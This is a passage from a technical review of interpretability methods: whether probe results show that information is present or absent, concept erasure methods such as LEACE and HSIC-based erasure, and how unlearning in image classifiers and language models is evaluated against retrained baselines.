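|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probe can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that this helps little with the real labels, so most of the probe's above-chance score must come from something else in the vectors.

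The study also shows why the number of vectors can be a poor guide to sampling error. On one task, judging causes, the probe for Qwen scored 0.524. If the roughly 40,000 labelled vectors were independent, this score would be about eight standard errors above chance. But they came from only 187 questions, and vectors from the same chain of reasoning are similar. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore split the data by question into fifths and scored each fifth with a probe trained on the rest. The standard deviation of the five scores was 0.053, more than twice the distance between 0.524 and chance.

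Neither control rules out cues from the question as a whole, such as how easy it is. Shuffling labels within a position moves them between questions, which breaks any link between the labels and how easy each question is. A probe trained on the real labels can still use that link, so its lead over the controls may partly reflect how easy the question is rather than what the model had worked out by that point in its reasoning.

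## Does a failed probe show that the information is gone?

A probe can score close to the baseline even when the representation contains the information. Malik and colleagues relied on a near-baseline score when they concluded that their compressed language model, Cloe, had lost most of its specialist knowledge. The linear probe's accuracy on four-way exam questions had fallen from 43.76% to 26.19%.

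To support that conclusion, the test needs enough questions, a probe known to work on such data, and evidence that other kinds of reader fail too. The test had enough questions, but it is less clear what score guessing would get. Before a final round of fine-tuning, Cloe answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions and got 22.97% right, so A must be the right answer to about 23% of them. Each of the other three letters is then right for nearly 26% of the questions on average. Always guessing the most common one would score at least that, so the probe may do no better than guessing.

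Malik and colleagues checked their probe on artificial vectors. It scored 100% when the vectors encoded the answer linearly and about 25% when they omitted the answer. The probe can also find answers in real activations. On those from the original model, it was almost as accurate as the model itself, which answered 44.72% of questions correctly. But these answers are easy for a linear probe to find, because the model's output layer computes them from the same activations using weighted sums. Malik and colleagues didn't test how faint a signal the probe could learn from its 8,000 training questions.

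It also reports no nonlinear probe, so the answers could be present in a form that weighted sums miss, for example because features overlap in superposition. The conclusion is false by the mutual information criterion if different questions still produce different vectors.

Another result in the study shows how much can depend on the test. When Malik and colleagues scored the models by the answer text to which each gave the highest probability, the original model got 27.0% on the exam and Cloe got 27.3%. By that test alone, the original model would seem to contain no more knowledge than Cloe, yet it gets 44.72% right when it answers with a letter. The probe results do show that Cloe lost something, because the same linear probe could read the answer at the last layer of the original model but not of Cloe. Loss of the underlying knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the study hasn't established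 it.

### When an adversary falls to chance

An earlier experiment shows how badly a failed classifier can mislead. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. The race labels were themselves predictions, based on the author's location and choice of words. One part of the network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from that vector. The encoder's training minimised

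(loss on sentiment) − (adversary's loss on race)

while the adversary's training minimised its own loss. The encoder thus learned to keep what helped with sentiment and to confuse the adversary.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time on the same 10,000 test tweets, about 12 standard errors above chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

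They repeated this with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, and with two more properties to hide. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Hidden property | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
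| Mention | Age group | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary finished at around 50% in every case. For gender, its score suggested complete removal, but the new classifier lost only 1.6 points.

The new classifier succeeds where the adversary failed, probably because it trains on fixed vectors, while the adversary had to learn as the encoder kept changing to defeat it. An encoder can defeat a particular adversary without removing much of the information. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. A classifier's failure is therefore informative only if it was trained from scratch on the final representation.

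### When every linear probe must fail

Linear methods remove information algebraically instead. The iterative method used in amnesic probing still removes directions until probes fail, but *LEACE* gives an exact condition. A representation is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor beats a constant one, if and only if the average representation is the same for every label.

If the average representation is the same for every label, the convexity argument used for the XOR clusters applies to any linear predictor Wr + b. The predictor's average output is W E[R] + b for every label, and a predictor that always outputs this constant does at least as well.

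For the other direction, start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, which gives each label i its overall frequency pᵢ. Now let the weights for label i move away from zero. The slope of the loss, in nats, is

E[(pᵢ − 1{Z = i}) R] = pᵢ (E[R] − E[R | Z = i])

where 1{Z = i} is 1 for examples with label i and 0 for all others. If the average for label i differs from the overall average, the slope isn't zero, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. The constant predictor can be the best one only if all these differences are zero.

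To make the averages equal, the LEACE method edits each vector by the formula

r′ = r − A⁺PA(r − E[R])

The matrix A "whitens" the vectors, giving them equal variance in every direction. P keeps only the directions that are correlated with the labels, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the vector to subtract. Subtracting it changes the vectors less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that makes the averages equal.

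With two labels and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

r′ = r − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(r − E[R])) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two labels' average vectors. Each vector moves parallel to δ, by an amount that depends on a linear estimate of its label.

For example, let r₁ = s + n and r₂ = n, where s is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, each label covers half the examples, and n is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The averages for the two labels differ only in r₁. Setting r₁ to zero would make them equal, with an average squared change of 1 + 4 = 5. LEACE instead subtracts r₁ − r₂, which equals s, from r₁, leaving (n, n). The average squared change is 1, and r₁ keeps its noise, which might matter for some other task.

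The four XOR clusters show that equal averages can leave information in place. The averages for "same" and "different" are already equal, so P is zero and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. If we instead want to erase the sign of r₁, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so LEACE sets r₁ to zero. No reader of any kind can then recover the sign of r₁, but the edit also destroys all information about whether the signs agree.

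He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on real networks in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They computed representations of celebrity photographs with four vision models and used LEACE to erase attributes from the representations. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554 across the four models, and small nonlinear networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

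The score of 0.5 is not evidence that the information was removed, because LEACE guarantees that score whatever else the vectors contain. The linear probes did slightly better on new photographs because LEACE equalises the averages only in the sample it was fitted on. This error shrinks as that sample grows relative to the number of activations. The nonlinear networks could succeed even with unlimited data, because the guarantee doesn't cover them.

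### What a later classifier can reveal

People often erase a property so that the decisions of a classifier trained on the edited vectors won't depend on it. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found that whether the classifier's output can still reveal the property depends on the number of labels the classifier can choose from.

Suppose a linear classifier uses a representation vector to choose between two professions, and an observer tries to guess the person's gender from that choice alone. The choice depends only on which side of a flat boundary the vector falls, so a linear probe could have made the same guess directly from the vector. If no linear probe can gain ε bits about gender, the observer can't either.

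The proof assumes probes that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. This assumption matters for the XOR clusters. An ordinary linear probe does no better than an even guess on them, but a classifier that uses the line cutting off the top right corner has an output that carries 0.31 bits about whether the signs agree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a two-valued probe can use the same line. If it assigns 75% probability to the more likely label on each side, its average loss is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. The clusters therefore satisfy linear guardedness but not the theorem's condition.

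With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Consider a softmax classifier with four labels and the weights

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1), α(1, −1)

When α is large, the four-label linear classifier identifies each vector's cluster, which determines whether the signs agree. Each boundary between two labels is a straight line, but the four regions together separate vectors whose signs agree from those whose signs differ, which no single line can do. Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to other arrangements of regions. As long as all vectors in a region share the same value of the property, some multiclass linear classifier reveals nearly the full bit.

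Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear erasure method to remove gender from BERT vectors of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender at most about 2% better than always guessing the more common one. Next, they trained softmax classifiers to assign whatever labels would best reveal gender. With four to eight labels, these recovered almost all the gender information. Predicting gender from the labels takes a second classifier, and the two together amount to a network with four to eight hidden units, which can also solve problems that a linear classifier cannot, such as XOR.

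These labels were optimized during training to reveal gender, so the experiment shows how much gender information a multiclass classifier can leak, not how much one leaks when trained for an ordinary purpose. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained two-way classifiers to distinguish real professions, the outputs leaked much less than labels chosen to reveal gender.

### Erasing against nonlinear readers

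Blocking nonlinear readers requires the entire distribution of vectors, not just the average, to be the same for every label. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measures the difference between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if they are identical. This measure compares the averages of infinitely many nonlinear features, and a Gaussian kernel makes that possible without computing each one. The best version of the method first applies a form of LEACE, then learns a projection onto fewer dimensions that minimizes the discrepancy.

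In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use a related measure called HSIC, which is zero only if the vectors and the property are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders that each reduce dependence on the unwanted property while trying to preserve dependence on the original vectors and, if labels are available, on the intended task. On BERT, Obliviator brought nonlinear classifiers close to guessing, whereas the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 points above it.

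Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also use HSIC but add a decoder, which receives the erased vector V together with the true value of the property Z and tries to reconstruct the original vector R. Training minimises

(squared reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(V, Z)

where λ sets how much independence counts. The reason for the decoder is easiest to see when the vectors take finitely many values. If R determines Z, and V is independent of Z, then

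I(R;V) = H(R | Z) − H(R | V, Z)

The first term on the right is fixed. The second is the decoder's uncertainty, so minimizing it preserves as much as possible of everything except Z. In the XOR example, an ideal encoder could keep r₁ and discard r₂. The sign of r₁ gives no information about whether the two signs agree, but a decoder that is told whether they agree can work out r₂. The encoder keeps one of the two bits that identify the cluster, which is the most that H(R | Z) allows.

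The next table shows results for BERT vectors of the biographies. Always guessing the most common label gives about 54% accuracy for gender and, according to Saillenfest and Lemberger, 33.5% for profession. The first three rows are their results, and the others are approximate values that Simai and colleagues report.

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
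| Matching distributions, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Matching distributions, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Reconstruction plus independence | 56 | 74 |

The two studies trained their own classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little. But the loss in profession accuracy varies greatly at similar levels of gender accuracy, which suggests that much of it is caused by the erasure method rather than by an unavoidable link between gender and profession. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced profession accuracy less with vectors from the larger language model DeepSeek than with vectors from BERT.

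Even 54.1% is probably above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger put random guessing at 53.5%, and with about 100,000 biographies in the test set, the standard error is about 0.16 points. Two measures of what remains can also disagree. An earlier method called FaRM left gender easier to predict than their projection did, at 58.8% accuracy, but describing the gender labels took more bits (236,900 compared with 193,500), which indicates that gender was better hidden. Projection was also less effective than two earlier nonlinear methods at removing race from representations of tweets. It left a nonlinear classifier at 57.2% accuracy after keeping only 15 dimensions, while the earlier methods lowered accuracy to 53.7% and preserved more information about sentiment.

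Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases perfectly under ideal conditions, including perfect reconstruction and exact independence between V and Z across the whole population. That independence already means that no reader of V alone can predict the property, so the theorem adds only that nothing else has been lost. Training on a finite sample doesn't ensure either condition. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the property, but gender and profession are related in these biographies. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when two properties are related, removing every trace of one also removes some information about the other. Probes or statistical tests are again needed to check whether a trained encoder has come close to independence, and these can detect only the kinds of dependence they are sensitive to.

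### Erased overall but readable within a group

If the vectors are independent of a property, a reader who knows nothing else cannot recover it from them, but a reader with other information may be able to. In the XOR example, the ideal encoder keeps r₁ and removes all information about agreement. Anyone who already knows r₂ can still compare the two signs and tell whether they agree.

He and colleagues studied this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays. A hospital might want to share the representations of such images so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but not reveal which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The two are closely related, since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

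When LEACE equalises the averages for images with and without a tube, this relationship causes trouble. Suppose, with rounder numbers, that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. Let one activation average 0 for patients with neither, and let a collapsed lung raise it by 1. The averages with and without a tube can then be equal only if a tube lowers the activation by 0.6:

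| | Lung not collapsed | Lung collapsed | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Tube | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

A linear probe finds no overall difference between patients with and without a tube. But a reader who knows the diagnosis can look at one column at a time, and within a column the activation shows whether the patient has a tube. The edit also makes the diagnosis harder to detect, because treated patients with a collapsed lung now average 0.4, closer to the healthy patients at 0.

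He and colleagues found both effects after applying LEACE to representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. An attacker without the diagnosis could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. The diagnosis alone, with no image, gives

½ + ½ (0.88 − 0.11) ≈ 0.886

so the erased vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. Yet among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker reached 0.771, well above the 0.578 that He and colleagues set as the limit for noise. A linear attacker reached 0.606. Part of this could come from applying LEACE to new images, but a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups when they fitted it on the same images they released.

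LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated patients became harder to diagnose than untreated ones. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

The medical result comes from a single pair of properties, and only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung. The celebrity photographs provide broader support. Across 85 pairs of attributes, attackers who knew one attribute could still detect the erased one with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the vision model.

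He and colleagues instead equalise the averages for tube and no tube separately within each diagnosis. This restored the linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung to 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, tubes were no harder for the strongest attackers to detect, with an AUROC of 0.767. The overall averages for tube and no tube are also no longer equal, which He and colleagues prove is unavoidable if a linear classifier is still to detect a collapsed lung. In the example above, closing the gap of 0.6 within each diagnosis changes the overall averages to 0.2 without a tube and 0.8 with one, so a linear probe that doesn't know the diagnosis can detect the tube again.

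## Does a successful probe show that the information survived?

When a probe detects something that a model was meant to forget, saying that the information is "still present" can mean two things. The activations may contain information about the current input, for example that the photograph the network is processing shows an airplane. Or the weights may retain a trace of the airplane photographs used in training.

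A probe measures a network's activations directly. But the information in those activations about an airplane comes from the photograph, and even a network that has never trained on airplanes may pass it on. The probe can then learn from its own training examples which activations go with the label "airplane". When Gao and colleagues probed networks after unlearning, they trained the probes on every class, including the one that unlearning had targeted.

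Finding a trace in the weights takes a comparison, because the question is how the weights would have turned out without the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a memorisation score for a single training example x:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

The probabilities reflect the random choices in training. A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, because only a network trained on it would call it a chair. A typical cat photograph scores near zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs.

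The standard definition of unlearning makes the same comparison for a whole set of data. Let θᵤ be the weights after unlearning and θᵣ the weights of a model retrained without the data. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set G of possible weights,

Pr[θᵣ ∈ G] ≤ e^ε Pr[θᵤ ∈ G] + δ

Pr[θᵤ ∈ G] ≤ e^ε Pr[θᵣ ∈ G] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, so no test can tell them apart. That includes probes, since activations depend only on the weights and the input. A clear difference in probe scores between unlearned and retrained models therefore shows that unlearning has not fully matched retraining. Unlearning may still fall short when the scores are equal, because the weights may differ in ways the probe doesn't detect.

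### One class out of ten

Gao and colleagues removed each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in turn. They compared several methods:

- **Random labelling** continues training with wrong labels on the forgotten photographs. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for them.
- **NegGrad+** raises the loss on the forgotten class while lowering it on the others.
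- **SVD** edits the weights, without training, to suppress directions that distinguish the class.
- **SCRUB** trains the network to agree with the original on retained classes and disagree on the forgotten one.
- **UNSIR** damages the class with specially generated noise, then repairs the rest.

The table gives the percentage of the forgotten class's test photographs that each reader classified correctly. The reader in the last column assigns each photograph to the class whose average activation vector is closest to the photograph's own.

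| Model | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

Probe accuracy stays well above the 10% expected from guessing after every unlearning method, but it is also well above 10% for a network retrained without the class. The retrained network scores 77.35% and the original scores 94.02%, so training on the class accounts for only about 17 points. Random labelling and SalUn each removed about 1.5 of those points, which supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion, for these two methods, that the network had hardly forgotten the class. SCRUB scores 2.6 points below the retrained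 network, which is within the sampling error of averages over ten classes.

NegGrad+ and SVD score well below the retrained model. Gao and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that zero is "the wrong target". The paper measures how far each layer's probe score is from the average of several retrained models. A score far above that average suggests that the method has hidden the data, while one far below it suggests that the method has erased more than retraining would, which is also detectable. SVD is 15.6 points below the average, about as far off as random labelling, which is 15.1 points above. The result also depends on the reader, since NegGrad+ is 10 points below the retrained model with the linear probe but 5 points above it with the nearest average.

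Gao and colleagues also show that a network can stop identifying a class that its activations still separate from the others. They repeated random labelling but let it change only the output layer. The network then correctly classified none of the examples from the forgotten class and 93.39% of the rest. Because every earlier layer was exactly as training on all ten classes had left it, a trace of the forgotten class certainly remained, and no probe was needed to show this.

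A calculation for a simpler form of NegGrad+ explains what happens in the output layer. It assumes that the activations for each class k have collapsed to a single average vector μₖ, that these averages are evenly spread, and that unlearning doesn't move them. The output weights for the forgotten class then become

wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1

These weights point directly away from the class's own average, so another class always fits better.

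Gao and colleagues' remedy is to fix each class's output weights to its average activation vector, so that unlearning has to change the activations. Combining this with UNSIR lowered the probe's score to 31.16%, while the network's accuracy on the retained classes was still 91.79%. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored about 85% on the versions with random labelling and SalUn, higher than on the retrained model, although Gao and colleagues say the combined methods consistently score lower. The networks themselves still recognised the forgotten class about 80% of the time.

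### When the retrained model scores higher

The probe can even score higher on the retrained model than on the original, as it did when Gao and colleagues removed one class at a time from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, on the forgotten classes, including results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Classes removed | Original | Retrained |
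|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.02 | 77.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.00 | 67.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.00 | 85.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.90 | 60.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.80 | 46.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.08 | 30.36 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained models' high scores to features that transfer between classes. A network that can tell birds, ships and trucks apart may respond to wings, metal and open sky, and a weighted sum of those responses can pick out airplanes. The results from removing more classes fit this explanation. The ten classes removed from CIFAR-100 made up two whole groups of related classes, which left fewer similar classes to learn from, and the retrained model scored well below the original.

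Transfer explains why the retrained model does well, but not why it would do better than the original. One possible reason is that the score counts only photographs of the forgotten class, so a probe can raise it by assigning that label too often. The retrained network by itself correctly classified 76.01% of photographs from the retained classes, but the probe on it managed only 74.09%. For the original network, the two figures were almost the same.

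The reversal may also be partly chance. Gao and colleagues tested only five single classes on CIFAR-100, with 100 test photographs each. Across those classes, the standard deviation was 11.6 points for the original model's scores and 5.9 for the retrained models' scores. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 10-point difference is less than two standard errors. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) removed ten classes, one at a time, from another image classifier. The original model recognised 85.4% of the forgotten photographs on average, and linear probes on the retrained models recognised 82.5%. The probes did better than the original for only two of the ten classes. So a retrained model often comes close to the original, but there is little evidence that it usually does better.

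### Comparing more than probe scores

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) also removed a class from CIFAR-10, using the same type of network. Its probe recognised only 45.14% of that class in a retrained model, 32 points less than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The choice of class is unlikely to explain the gap, since Gao and colleagues' scores had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points across classes. Yong and colleagues started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, but that should have made the features more useful. They trained the probe for only ten passes through the data with small steps, so it may not have finished learning.

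A retrained baseline from one study can't be used in another. Two of Yong and colleagues' unlearning methods, SSD and Amnesiac, left probe scores of 70% and 75%, which would pass against a baseline of 77% but fail against the study's own baseline of 45%.

Yong and colleagues also compare the networks' geometry, using the similarity score CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The rows of X and Y are two networks' activations for the same photographs. XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of photographs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second network. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

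They also tested how quickly each model could relearn the class from five photographs, by counting the passes it needed to recognise 90% of the class's test photographs. All four unlearned models in the table had almost completely forgotten the class at the output.

| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained models | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | 0.580 | not applicable |
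| Retrained | 45.14 | 0.800 | 44–48, in 7 of 10 models |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 0.517 | 4–5, in 3 of 3 runs |
| SSD | 70.24 | 0.603 | 25–35, in 3 of 3 runs |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | 0.630 | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 0.087 | never, in 3 runs |

SCRUB matches the retrained model on the probe. But its activations for the forgotten photographs are less similar to those of retrained models, as measured by CKA, than the original model's were. CKA among ten retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, so random variation in training doesn't explain the difference.

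A second comparison measures the direction in which SCRUB and retraining each shift the average activation vector from the original model's. On the forgotten photographs, SCRUB's shift has a cosine of 0.925 with retraining's, close to the 0.934 to 0.960 found among retrained models. On the retained photographs the cosine is −0.280, compared with 0.44 to 0.65 among retrained models. Cosines between shifts can be positive because both shifts start from the same point. If the average vectors of the original model and two others were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the two shifts would be 0.5. The retrained models' positive values on the retained photographs therefore don't establish that retraining shifts the average vector in a particular direction, though SCRUB's negative value is still unlike theirs.

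Neither measure shows that information about the class survived, because any disturbance can make a network unlike a retrained one. UNSIR had a CKA of only 0.017, but it had also reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 28%. The difference from retraining may come from the unlearning method rather than from the deleted photographs.

Relearning gives better evidence of a surviving trace, since every model receives the same five photographs. SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than the retrained models did and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained models. SCRUB also recovered quickly, but this is weak evidence of a trace because its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. Amnesiac never relearned the class, although its probe score was 30 points above the retrained model's, so a high probe score evidently doesn't guarantee easy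 relearning. These results are only suggestive because there were so few runs.

### Probes that write answers

Language models raise a further problem, because the probe may learn the forgotten facts while it trains. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested several methods for unlearning 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Their probe is a new output layer that turns one layer's activations into next-token probabilities, so it can write a whole answer. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and trains on 80% of the forgotten questions, leaving the other 20% for testing.

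For almost all the methods, probes on intermediate layers recovered more correct answers than the model gave. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with news articles and hazardous biology, and concluded that the methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

Testing on new questions shows that the probe did more than memorise whole answers, but it could still have learned facts that help with several questions. If the split was random, the probe was trained on about 16 answers about each author and tested on about four new questions. A training answer that mentions an author's genre could help with a test question about that author's books. The probe is also large, since an output layer for the one-billion-parameter Llama model in this experiment has about 260 million weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests which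 add information make it hard to separate what a model already knew from what the test taught it.

A probe's correct answer may also come from the model's other knowledge. One question about the news articles was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Probes on three unlearned models correctly gave 2005, while the models' own outputs gave other years. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model that never saw the article might give the same answer.

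Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the most useful control, which would be the same probe on a model never trained on the forgotten material. For TOFU this would take little compute, because the invented authors enter only during fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune a fresh copy on the remaining authors and train the same probe on it. If that probe answered as many questions correctly, the original result would be no evidence of a surviving trace. It would also help to keep all questions about an author on the same side of the train-test split, and to add a control task with made-up answers.

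*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains its probe without the deleted material. Its models learn artificial sequences built from rules, and fine-tuning later deletes some of those rules. The linear probe is trained only on sequences that follow the kept rules, then tested on sequences where a deleted rule replaces a kept one. It can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule the same way as the kept ones. The equivalent for TOFU would be training the probe on retained authors and testing it on forgotten ones. Success would be much harder to attribute to the probe, though failure could simply mean that the model represents the two groups differently.

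Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that an output layer can ignore a direction in the activations that carries the answer S. The information in the activations is then at least

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

Here μ_S is the average position along that direction for each answer, N(μ_S) measures how spread out those averages are, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The bound concerns information in the activations, not a trace in the weights. If every question has one correct answer and its own vector, the mutual information equals the full entropy H(S), even in a model that was never trained on any text about the authors.

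### Influence or recovery

Triantafillou and colleagues recommend using two terms for what researchers call unlearning. "Untraining" removes the effect of a given list of examples, while "unlearning" removes a whole concept, including what the model learned from examples not on the list. Untraining is compared with a model retrained without the listed examples, and unlearning with a model retrained without any example of the concept. These two reference models are the same when the list covers an entire class, as in the image experiments.

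Retraining is the right standard when the concern is the influence of data. Someone who withdraws their photographs can ask for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Such a model may still classify those photographs correctly, because it learned from other people's photographs. Forcing it to misclassify them would damage what it learned legitimately, and the unusual errors could reveal the deletion.

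PARS, a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, may remove too much. It trains the model to defeat the best probes at several layers. They then check for signs of past training with a score based on the probability the model assigns to the least likely tokens in the forgotten text. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods −3.1 to −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but the scale is in standard deviations, so −104.6 is extraordinarily low. Without a model retrained without that text for comparison, the score could as easily indicate excessive removal as success.

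A stricter standard makes sense when the worry is that someone could recover the information later. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that nobody can recover it by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. If a model might help someone build a weapon, the danger remains even if a retrained model would help just as much. The danger is also the same whether the knowledge survived or the model can work it out from what remains.

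However, even a model that never had the data can fail a literal version of this standard. Probes recognised the missing class in retrained image networks, and seven of Yong and colleagues' ten retrained models learned it from five photographs. A workable version has to specify the attacker's resources, such as access to activations, labelled examples and computing power, and how much recovery counts as failure.

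The two standards can conflict within a single method. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) aims for a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retained data, but it also requires zero mutual information between the edited activations and the forgotten inputs. A retrained network doesn't normally meet that requirement. If the forgotten inputs are airplane photographs, for example, it still responds differently to different photographs. A network that met the requirement would respond to all of them alike, which would make it easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

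Lowering probe scores doesn't necessarily make the information harder to recover, either. PARS builds on an earlier method, NPO, and on TOFU it reduced the share of forgotten questions that the model itself answered correctly from 18.6% to 13.0%. After brief fine-tuning on forgotten material, both models answered 20.4% correctly. PARS did make recovery harder on the news articles. After similar fine-tuning, it scored 26.8 for reproducing the forgotten text, compared with 41.5 for NPO.
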